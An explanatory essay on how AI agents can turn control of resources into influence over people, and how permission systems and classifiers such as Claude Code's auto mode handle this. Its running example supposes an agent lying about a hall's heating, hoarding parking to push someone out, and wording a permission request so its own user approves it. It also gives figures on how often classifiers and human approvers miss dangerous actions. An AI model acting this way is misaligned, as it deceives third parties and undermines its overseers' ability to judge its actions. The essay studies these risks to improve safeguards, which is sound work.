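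The same argument implies that an owner has this power only to the extent that others need the thing. The owner of the other hall in route A can make demands of the choir if it has nowhere else to sing, but not if there are five more halls on the same street.

The choir's agent owns nothing, but an agent with the only password to the booking database can keep everybody out of the town hall without any right to do so. Cohen was writing about legal rights and distinguishes property from mere possession, as a court would. Until a court or the council steps in, however, the people who need the hall are in much the same position as they would be if the agent owned it.

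In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith describes three ways to get people to comply, which are paying them, making refusal painful, and persuading them. Payment usually requires things, and so does most punishment, so an AI that controls enough things can use two of the three without being persuasive. Among the booking routes, E is payment, C and D are persuasion, and F is closest to punishment, although nobody announces a penalty. B fits none of the three because the agent doesn't need Ana to comply.

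### Offers, threats and baselines

One reply to Cohen is that payment is much less worrying than punishment, because an offer adds an option while a threat takes one away. An AI that could only make offers might therefore get people's help without being able to force anyone.

The usual starting point for this distinction is Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In the summary given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party coerces another when it

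1. aims to keep the other from doing something;
2. tells the other something;
3. indicates by this that it will make that choice less attractive;
4. is believable;
5. succeeds, so that the other doesn't do it;
6. succeeds partly because the other wants to avoid the announced consequence.

These conditions exclude route B, which bypasses Ana's will, and route F as first described, because the agent reserves the parking without telling her anything. Some philosophers object to leaving out direct force. Prisons, for example, hold people with both walls and penalties for escape, and whoever runs the prison may not care which of the two keeps them in.

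Suppose the agent does write to Ana and says it will release the parking if she swaps dates. To decide whether this is an offer or a threat, we ask whether what happens if she refuses is worse than some baseline. Nozick's baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline.

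The two baselines conflict in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Compared with what usually happens, the proposal is an offer, because a slave who refuses is no worse off than on any other day. Compared with what ought to happen, it is a threat. Nozick would settle such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

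| What the agent proposes to Ana | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Swap and receive £200 | Offer | Offer |
| Swap, or the choir will reserve all the parking | Threat | Threat only if reserving spaces to keep others out wrongs her |
| Swap, and the choir will release parking it has already reserved | Threat if "usually" means before the reservations, offer if it means after | Same as above |
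| Swap, or the choir will alter the database | Threat | Threat |

The £200 is an offer on both baselines, since Ana keeps the hall if she refuses and nobody owes her the money. The parking proposal is harder to classify, because she and her members usually find spaces there but may have no right to them. If we follow Nozick and use the baseline she prefers, it is a threat. The third proposal is harder still, because the agent created the shortage that it now offers to end. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's suggestion, which would cover this case, that an offer can coerce if the person making it is actively preventing the other from being better off. This would apply equally to an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while stopping them from finding work elsewhere.

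A designer who wanted an AI to make offers but no threats would therefore have to tell it what people are entitled to expect. The baselines in impact penalties don't contain this information, so the slave owner's proposal makes nobody worse off relative to them.

Even a genuine offer can be hard to refuse. Joel Feinberg, also discussed by Kiener, thinks an offer is coercive when the only alternative is unacceptable, whether or not the person making the offer caused the problem. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Cohen makes a similar point about the miner or steel worker who needs a job and has little real freedom to bargain. Ana can easily turn down £200, but somebody who needed it for rent might not be able to. The reply to Cohen therefore works for people who already have enough, but less well for people in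 need.

### AI agents that hire people

Agents can already make offers of this kind. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and hire people to do them. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, listing over 100 countries between them, and suggests sending someone to inspect a shop front, collect a package or document an event. A user can let an agent choose the worker. The service holds the payment until the customer reviews proof of the work and approves it.

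*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analyses 303 listings collected from the site on 20 February 2026. The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of listings paid less than $10. Ninety-nine listings (32.7%) came through interfaces built for software instead of the ordinary website. People can use those interfaces too, so an AI may not have written all 99, and the count excludes listings from agents that operated the website through a browser.

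Workers couldn't easily tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used the software interfaces. By the end of May, more listings carried labels other than human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 listings that advertised an actual task, of which 72 named an agent or bot as the requester. Those 72 came from only 20 display names, and users or the platforms supplied the labels, so the number of AI employers is still unclear.

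It's also unclear how many people they hired. In February, 37 listings had the status "completed", but 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. By May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. YeckehZaare also searched two rival markets and found one listing on the first and none on the second. According to its profile at its investor, Y Combinator, the company runs live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, partly to learn how agents hire workers and spend money. This suggests that the company is still finding out what agents can do with the people they hire. The listings show that an agent with a budget can ask for physical work, but provide little evidence about how often anyone does the work.

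The listings do provide some evidence about bargaining power. The median listing in February had 29 applications, so a requester who lost one worker could usually turn to another. In May, 48.5% of the tasks required action in the physical world, 30.9% required proof of identity and 24.4% required workers to use or verify an online account. The posted price doesn't show what workers have to reveal to get paid. Listings with an agent or bot label required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks more often than those with a human label (75.0% against 55.3%). YeckehZaare treats this difference only as a hypothesis, since he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

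Any single worker can ignore a $25 listing, so an agent's power over that person is usually slight. But the agent can still get somebody to act, without having power over anyone in particular. This matters for designers trying to keep an AI away from people. A rule against contacting Ana wouldn't stop the choir's agent from paying a stranger to knock on her door, unless the rule also covered what the agent buys.

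### Persuasion that raises money

Influence over people can also bring control of things. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of their study with championship debaters. They recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best performers, to raise money for the same charity by text chat. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

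Of the 2,888 people in the experiment, 1,528 talked to the AI, 1,019 talked to a canvasser, and 341 had a non-political chat as a comparison. The persuasive conversations had a median length of ten minutes. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

| | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
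| Canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI raised more than three times as much extra money per person as the canvassers. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

The sums were tiny, though, since 21.3p for each of 1,528 conversations comes to about £325 for the whole experiment. Because of the £1 limit, nobody knows how much people would have given from their own savings. Participants had also agreed to take part in paid online studies. The money went to the charity, so neither the AI nor its operator gained control of anything. An operator who named a different recipient might get a different result, since Save the Children was well known and the canvassers' firm had chosen to work with it.

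About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to make a new donation decision and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. But the charity still had the earlier donations. Temporary persuasion can therefore give someone lasting control of things, if they collect the money, signature or password before the effect wears off.

Another of their experiments shows the opposite conversion, of a technical resource into influence. In conversations about policy, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half, roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI was still persuasive, but the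 result suggests that a designer could reduce an AI's influence over people by limiting its output, which is easy to measure.

### Scoring the two kinds of power separately

If the two kinds of influence convert into each other, it would be useful to record each one and see which comes first. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, is an early attempt to score several kinds of power in the same agent. The agent plays text adventure games. At each step, it reads a scene and picks an action from a list, and it earns reward by reaching the game's goals.

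*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes how the benchmark divides power into inputs (the agent's resources) and outputs (its prospective influence over the world). The researchers sorted the game variables that track what the player has into types of resource. Prospective influence is harder to observe, so they approximated it with *exercised power*, the impact the agent actually had as it played. They labelled 572,322 scenes, recording the player's physical, financial and social impact separately, along with how everyone affected fared and whether the player had committed any of 13 kinds of ethical violation.

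The researchers scored each agent against the average of 1,000 random playthroughs. An agent trained to maximize reward was less moral and less averse to power than one that chose at random. Simple measures, such as instructing a language model to behave ethically, reduced the harm. The result was useful in 2023 because people had mostly argued about power-seeking in theory. However, the games' writers decided whether seeking power would be rewarded.

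Separate labels let a researcher find out whether an agent tends to use money or people, but the labels alone can't show that it turned one into the other. If a player bribes a guard, the scene could reasonably count as both financial and social impact, and the player may also gain a key that counts as a resource. To show that the money led to the social impact, a researcher would have to take away the player's money and check whether the social impact fell. A researcher could run that experiment in the games, which can be replayed from the same point, though the result would still depend on how the writer imagined the guard.

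Measuring only exercised power also misses power that an agent holds but doesn't use. If the choir's agent controlled every parking space in town and let everyone park, its measured impact on Ana would be zero, although it could stop her from parking tomorrow.

### Losing influence without anyone's persuasion

So far, an AI has gained influence by offering something, withholding something or talking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose influence because nobody needs their work any more.

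The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Most people have money to spend, on coffee for example, because somebody needs their work.

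If AI does people's work more cheaply, workers earn less and can buy less. Strikes also become less effective, because employers can use AI to replace the strikers. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to competitors that let AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their wages. Each of these changes can make the others worse, for example when rich companies use their money to get favourable laws. By the end of this process, people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to get even food and shelter.

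Owners have power over people who need their property, as Cohen argues, but workers also have some power over owners who need their labour. An AI that replaces the workers removes that power without having to contact them. In Dahl's terms, a threat to strike no longer raises the probability of better pay. Definitions of manipulation wouldn't cover this, because the workers may understand exactly what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to influence public opinion during this process, but the loss of bargaining power doesn't depend on those attempts.

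The most serious objection is that work isn't the only source of influence. Retired people vote, and shareholders direct companies without working in them. If people own the AI systems and the systems do what their owners want, replacing workers moves influence from some people to others. That could be very unjust, but humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if the owners lost control as well, which requires a further argument.

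Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee, and that owners who insist on overseeing it will fall behind competitors. They add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can't meet basic needs. Human ownership and generous redistribution could allow relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment.

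Their answers make the further step plausible but don't establish it. Owners have a strong interest in keeping what they own, and could accept slower growth to stay in control, at least if their competitors did the same. But the objection relies on votes and property rights continuing to work. Both depend on a state that enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state would need its citizens less. The objection is therefore strongest while people still have enough other influence to defend those rights.

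RentAHuman predicts more optimistically, in its Y Combinator profile, that AI will create demand for more human work. The company has an obvious interest in this being true. Even if it is, workers gain bargaining power only when employers can't easily replace them, and 29 people applying for a $25 task have little of it.

### When control of things gives little influence

Whether an AI's control of things gives it influence over people depends largely on what else those people can use. Suppose Ana's chess club needs 12 parking spaces and a choir's AI agent reserves 60. If there are 400 spaces nearby, 340 remain and the agent gains no influence over Ana. If there are 65, five remain and the club needs seven of the spaces the agent holds. The agent controls 60 spaces in both cases, so a record of its reservations wouldn't show how much influence they gave it.

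A small holding is therefore usually harmless as long as plenty of substitutes remain. This is a reason to limit how much of any one resource an agent can control, but the limit has to account for what other agents control. If ten agents each reserve 39 of the 400 spaces, each has less than a tenth of them, but only ten spaces are left. This can happen without coordination, and could easily happen if ten choirs used the same software.

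An AI that controls something with no good substitute gains influence over the people who need it, even if it never communicates with anyone. Drivers may be able to use another car park, but a patient can't replace the only hospital that offers a treatment, and a town can't quickly replace its electricity supply. An agent could hold an enormous amount of something that nobody else wanted without gaining any influence over people.

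When substitutes are scarce, rights can make it harder to turn control over things into influence over people. If the council guarantees bookings and corrects its database quickly, altering a record gives the choir no lasting benefit. If the council lets anyone reserve any number of parking spaces, Ana's right to the hall is worth less than it seems. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, criticizes Cohen for suggesting that private property and state power simply trade off against each other. Merrill says strong property rights need a good deal of help from the state in dealings with strangers and with people who buy and sell. Ana's booking is such a right, because she can keep the hall from a stranger's software only if the council takes her side.

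Enforceable rights protect people less from offers than from seizure. Ana's claim to the hall protects her from having it taken, but it also gives her something to sell, and the agent can keep raising its offer. That may not be a problem for someone who can afford to refuse. Someone who can't needs other protection, such as a second source of income or a rule that certain things are not for sale.

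## How do permission systems for AI agents handle actions that work through people?

In everyday use, a *permission system* usually enforces the limits on what an AI agent can control. It is a set of software rules that specify which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it can't take at all. Engineers built these systems mainly to stop agents from deleting files or leaking data. But an agent that can send email can also change what people do, so the same rules have to cover those effects on people too.

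### What happens to one request

An AI agent acts by making a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For an email tool, the arguments are the recipient, the subject and the text. The model only writes the request. A separate program checks it against the rules, then runs it, blocks it or refers it to a person for a decision.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents these steps for Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Users can write three kinds of rule. An *allow* rule lets a matching call run without asking the user, an *ask* rule makes Claude Code check with the user first, and a *deny* rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. So if a user denies every command for a cloud service, a rule allowing one harmless command for that service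 has no effect.

Claude Code enforces these permission rules whatever the model does. An instruction in the prompt, such as "leave the archive alone", affects what Claude tries to do but doesn't change its permissions.

Many calls match no rule. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about most calls that edit files, run commands or use the network. In *auto mode*, it allows read-only actions and edits inside the project, with a few exceptions, and a second AI model, the *classifier*, reviews nearly everything else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow, so this kind of check now applies to much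 more than coding.

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the design of permission systems to the questions of what an agent can touch and when it must ask for approval. A designer could answer both without considering how a message affects the person who reads it.

### An agent with £50 and an email account

Suppose the choir lets its agent spend up to £50, edit its own calendar and send email. In Claude Code, the calendar needs only one allow rule. The budget is harder, because a rule can compare an argument only with fixed text or a pattern, and no pattern means "50 or less". The choir would need a *hook*, a small program that runs before each call and can block it, allow it or require the user's approval. The hook would have to keep a running total, because small purchases, such as sixty parking spaces at 50p each, add up.

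Agents often access email through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Claude Code's settings file accepts rules for such a tool only as a whole, so the choir can allow every email, require approval for each one, or block them all. A hook could also check the recipient. The choir decides to allow every email.

| Route | What the agent asks to do | Result |
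|---|---|---|
| A. Rent another hall | Pay £45 | Goes ahead |
| B. Alter the database | Change a council record | Fails, since the choir gave the agent no access |
| C. True reasons | Email Ana | Goes ahead |
| D. False heating story | Email Ana | Goes ahead |
| E. £200 | Email Ana, then pay her | The email goes out, but the payment fails |
| F. Reserve the parking | Pay £30 for sixty spaces | Goes ahead |

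The honest letter and the lie go to the same recipient through the same tool. Only the text differs, and none of these rules depends on the text, so C and D get the same result. F passes because it is cheap.

In E, the budget blocks the payment but doesn't stop the agent from offering Ana money it has no permission to spend. By the time the payment fails, she may have already moved the chess club. To prevent this, the choir would need a rule about what the agent may promise, which is again a rule about the text.

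An ask rule for email would let the choir's organizer read both letters before they were sent. This would stop the lie only if the organizer knew that the heating worked, or wondered how the agent could know that it didn't work.

### What are the rules meant to prevent?

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker label whether the tool only reads, whether it might destroy something, whether repeating a call has a further effect, and whether it reaches outside parties. An email tool changes something and reaches outsiders, but sending a message normally destroys nothing. The labels describe the tool, not each call, so every email gets the same ones. They are also only hints, and the standard's developers warn against relying on them when they come from an untrusted source.

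OpenAI took a similar approach when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent asked for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and the user had to supervise while it sent email. OpenAI thus treated all email as equally serious, whether honest or dishonest.

Two research designs from 2025 are more precise. One of them, Progent, lets a developer set conditions on each tool's arguments, which a program then checks exactly. The choir could use it to restrict email to its own members, for example, so that the agent couldn't write to Ana. It couldn't use an exact condition to allow only true statements, because a program can't tell whether a statement is true by matching its text.

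In CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model turns the user's request into a short program. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted material such as incoming email. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to see it. Before an email goes out, the system can check that the recipient is allowed to see everything in it.

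That check would stop the agent from sending Ana the singers' phone numbers. It could also stop the honest letter. Suppose the choir can't change its date because a soloist is having an operation the following week. If the agent learned this from a private message, the system might block the letter because Ana has no right to that information. A letter with a made-up story about the heating would pass because it contains nobody's private information.

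The classifier in Claude Code raises a similar problem. Anthropic's default list of blocked actions includes one rule about content sent to other people. Claude must not include sensitive details, such as code names, email addresses and account numbers, that the user hasn't authorized for that recipient. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier also treats any destination that isn't on the user's trusted list as a possible leak, and that would include Ana's inbox.

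The default list treats a comment as an action if it works as a command to other software. For example, it blocks Claude from posting a comment that makes a bot release a new version of a product. The documented list has no such entry for a message that gets a person to do something, partly because a person can refuse, which makes the message's effect less predictable than that of a command to a bot.

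Other people do appear in the rules, though mostly as owners of things. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, sorts the block rules into four groups:

- destroying or leaking data;
- weakening security;
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust;
- skipping reviews or affecting others.

The last group covers shared systems and jobs that the agent didn't create, so it would probably cover the booking database. The default list also stops Claude from merging code changes that no human has approved, which protects a person's decision, though the decision is about code.

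When Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions, it had a model score harm from 0 to 10. The scale's examples were overwriting a scratch file (0), deleting rows from a working database (7), and leaking a company's entire source code (10). These examples are sensible for a coding agent, but they mean the results are little help in judging how well auto mode would protect someone like Ana from a lie.

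### Letting a model read the email

A classifier can at least read the text of an email, which is one of the arguments in the tool call, so it would see that one letter mentions a soloist and the other mentions the heating. But Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes what the agent's tools return, so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier.

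Anthropic describes the aim as judging what the agent did rather than what it said. That distinction is clear for most coding work, but when the agent emails Ana, the action consists of what it says. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, so if the agent looked up the heating on the council's website, the classifier couldn't tell a real notice from an invented one. Anthropic accepts this limitation in a similar case, where the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

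Users can add their own rules in ordinary English, which the classifier interprets. A clear instruction from the user can override *soft* rules, but nothing the user says can override *hard* ones. The choir could write a hard rule such as "Don't tell anyone outside the choir a fact that the user hasn't stated." The classifier could apply this without knowing anything about the boiler, because it would only have to compare the email with the user's messages. The rule would stop the lie, but it would also stop the agent from giving true reasons it had found for itself, which may be a reasonable tradeoff.

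No fixed pattern could express that rule, and the classifier's ability to apply it also helps with vague requests. If a user says "clean up my branches" (old lines of work on a program), a fixed rule either permits deletion or doesn't, while the classifier can infer that the user probably didn't mean to delete the copies that colleagues use.

The drawback is that the user can no longer be sure what will happen. In tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

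A limit the user states in conversation can also disappear if the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

All of this concerns the user's consent. Even a classifier that judged consent perfectly would check only whether the choir had agreed to the email. If the organizer typed "tell Ana the heating will be off", the agent would have a direct and specific instruction, and nothing in the default list would clearly forbid following it. The system protects users from their agents, and protects other people mainly where an agent might damage or expose something of theirs. Whether the agent should refuse such an instruction depends on how its developer has trained it.

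### Written rules on manipulation and on resources

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. These documents guide training rather than blocking actions as a permission system does, and the model then has to apply what it has learned.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did this because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five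 Core Values* (2026).

These values separate C from D. True reasons help Ana understand what she is choosing, while the heating story is dishonest and makes her choice worse. The wording also seems to cover Ana, even though she isn't the user. In February 2025, OpenAI had described the aim more narrowly, as helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda. The choir's agent has an agenda by design, but it isn't steering its user.

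The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits a model from pursuing goals of its own, such as accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. An agent that reserves sixty parking spaces to get the choir a hall is serving the user's goal, so this rule wouldn't obviously apply. The model would have to object on other grounds, such as the value of minimizing harm, which includes considering foreseeable consequences.

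Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and not to gain or keep power in unauthorized ways. The rule on manipulation restricts Claude's methods and protects everyone it deals with, while the rule on power depends on permission, such as the choir's permission for its agent to spend £50.

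The constitution also offers a rough test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the covertness criterion in research on manipulation, and it works surprisingly well for F, where the agent would have to be comfortable telling Ana that it took the parking to make her leave. However, an agent that was open about this would pass the test, even though Ana's members would still have nowhere to park.

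The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the two editions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and in practice. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The heating story would be such an example, since it is dishonest, harmful and bad for Ana's agency. The parking case would be a better one, because the agent tells no lies, keeps to its budget and serves its user.

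Fixed rules and trained judgement fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. A deny rule keeps the agent out of the database even if the model wrongly tries to access it, and anyone can read the rule beforehand. But the rule can't block unfair letters while allowing fair ones. A well-trained model may refuse to write an unfair letter even when the user asks for one, but the choir can't check this in advance by reading the model's settings.

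### The person who approves

An ask rule hands the decision to a person, but the agent influences that person by choosing which actions to propose and often by supplying the description the person reads first.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

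| What people reviewed | How often they refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude's plan for a task | 39% |
| The dangerous command in the test | 13.6% |
| The dangerous command, early in a session | about 17% |
| The dangerous command, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that the testers blocked.

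People might take more care with their own files than testers do in an artificial environment, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but these reasons are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The drop over a session is probably the more useful finding for anyone designing approvals, because it means that each extra question makes the next answer less reliable. The model from the work on human power, in which an AI does best to ask for confirmation once, leaves out this effect because it keeps the person's error rate fixed.

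Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

The test also covered only commands whose danger was visible in the text. A false email would probably be harder to catch, because a sentence like "The heating will be off on 12 June" looks harmless, and the choir's organizer may welcome the information.

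In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the permission prompt shows the agent's short description, "Run the test suite", above the exact command. Anthropic removes such descriptions before a request reaches the classifier, because they might sway its decision, but the human approver sees both. People need some explanation to understand a technical command, so hiding the description from them wouldn't be an improvement. But they can end up judging the agent's account of an action instead of the action itself.

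For F, the agent could accurately describe its request as either "Pay £30 for parking on 12 June" or "Reserve 60 of the 65 free spaces near the town hall, so that the chess club moves". The organizer would probably approve the first and might well refuse the second. If the agent chose the first because it was more likely to be approved, it would be covertly influencing its own user, which would also meet most of the criteria for manipulation.

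A designer can make this less likely. Claude Code offers to stop asking about a kind of action only when the prompt can show everything the user would be allowing. A user who refuses an action can give a reason, which Claude receives before it continues. A prompt could also have a fixed field where the agent lists the people an action will affect and what it expects them to do, though somebody would have to check that the agent filled it in honestly.

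Asking users about whole plans might help even more. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, perhaps because a plan shows what the steps are for. Sixty reservations that each look harmless alone no longer do in a plan that begins "make the town hall inconvenient for Ana". The 39% figure is only weak evidence for this, since people also reject plans that are safe but not what they wanted.

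At least one user already supervises Claude more closely when its work affects other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he returns to manual approval and checks each comment before it goes out. A designer could copy this by requiring approval only for actions that would reach someone outside the team. The choir's organizer would then read every letter to Ana but not every change to the calendar.

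However, even a careful organizer approves actions on the choir's behalf, and nobody in this arrangement acts for Ana, whose booking is at stake. The council could require Ana to confirm any change to her booking, which would stop an altered record from taking effect, whichever agent wrote it. This requirement wouldn't help with the heating story, because Ana would believe it and confirm the change herself.
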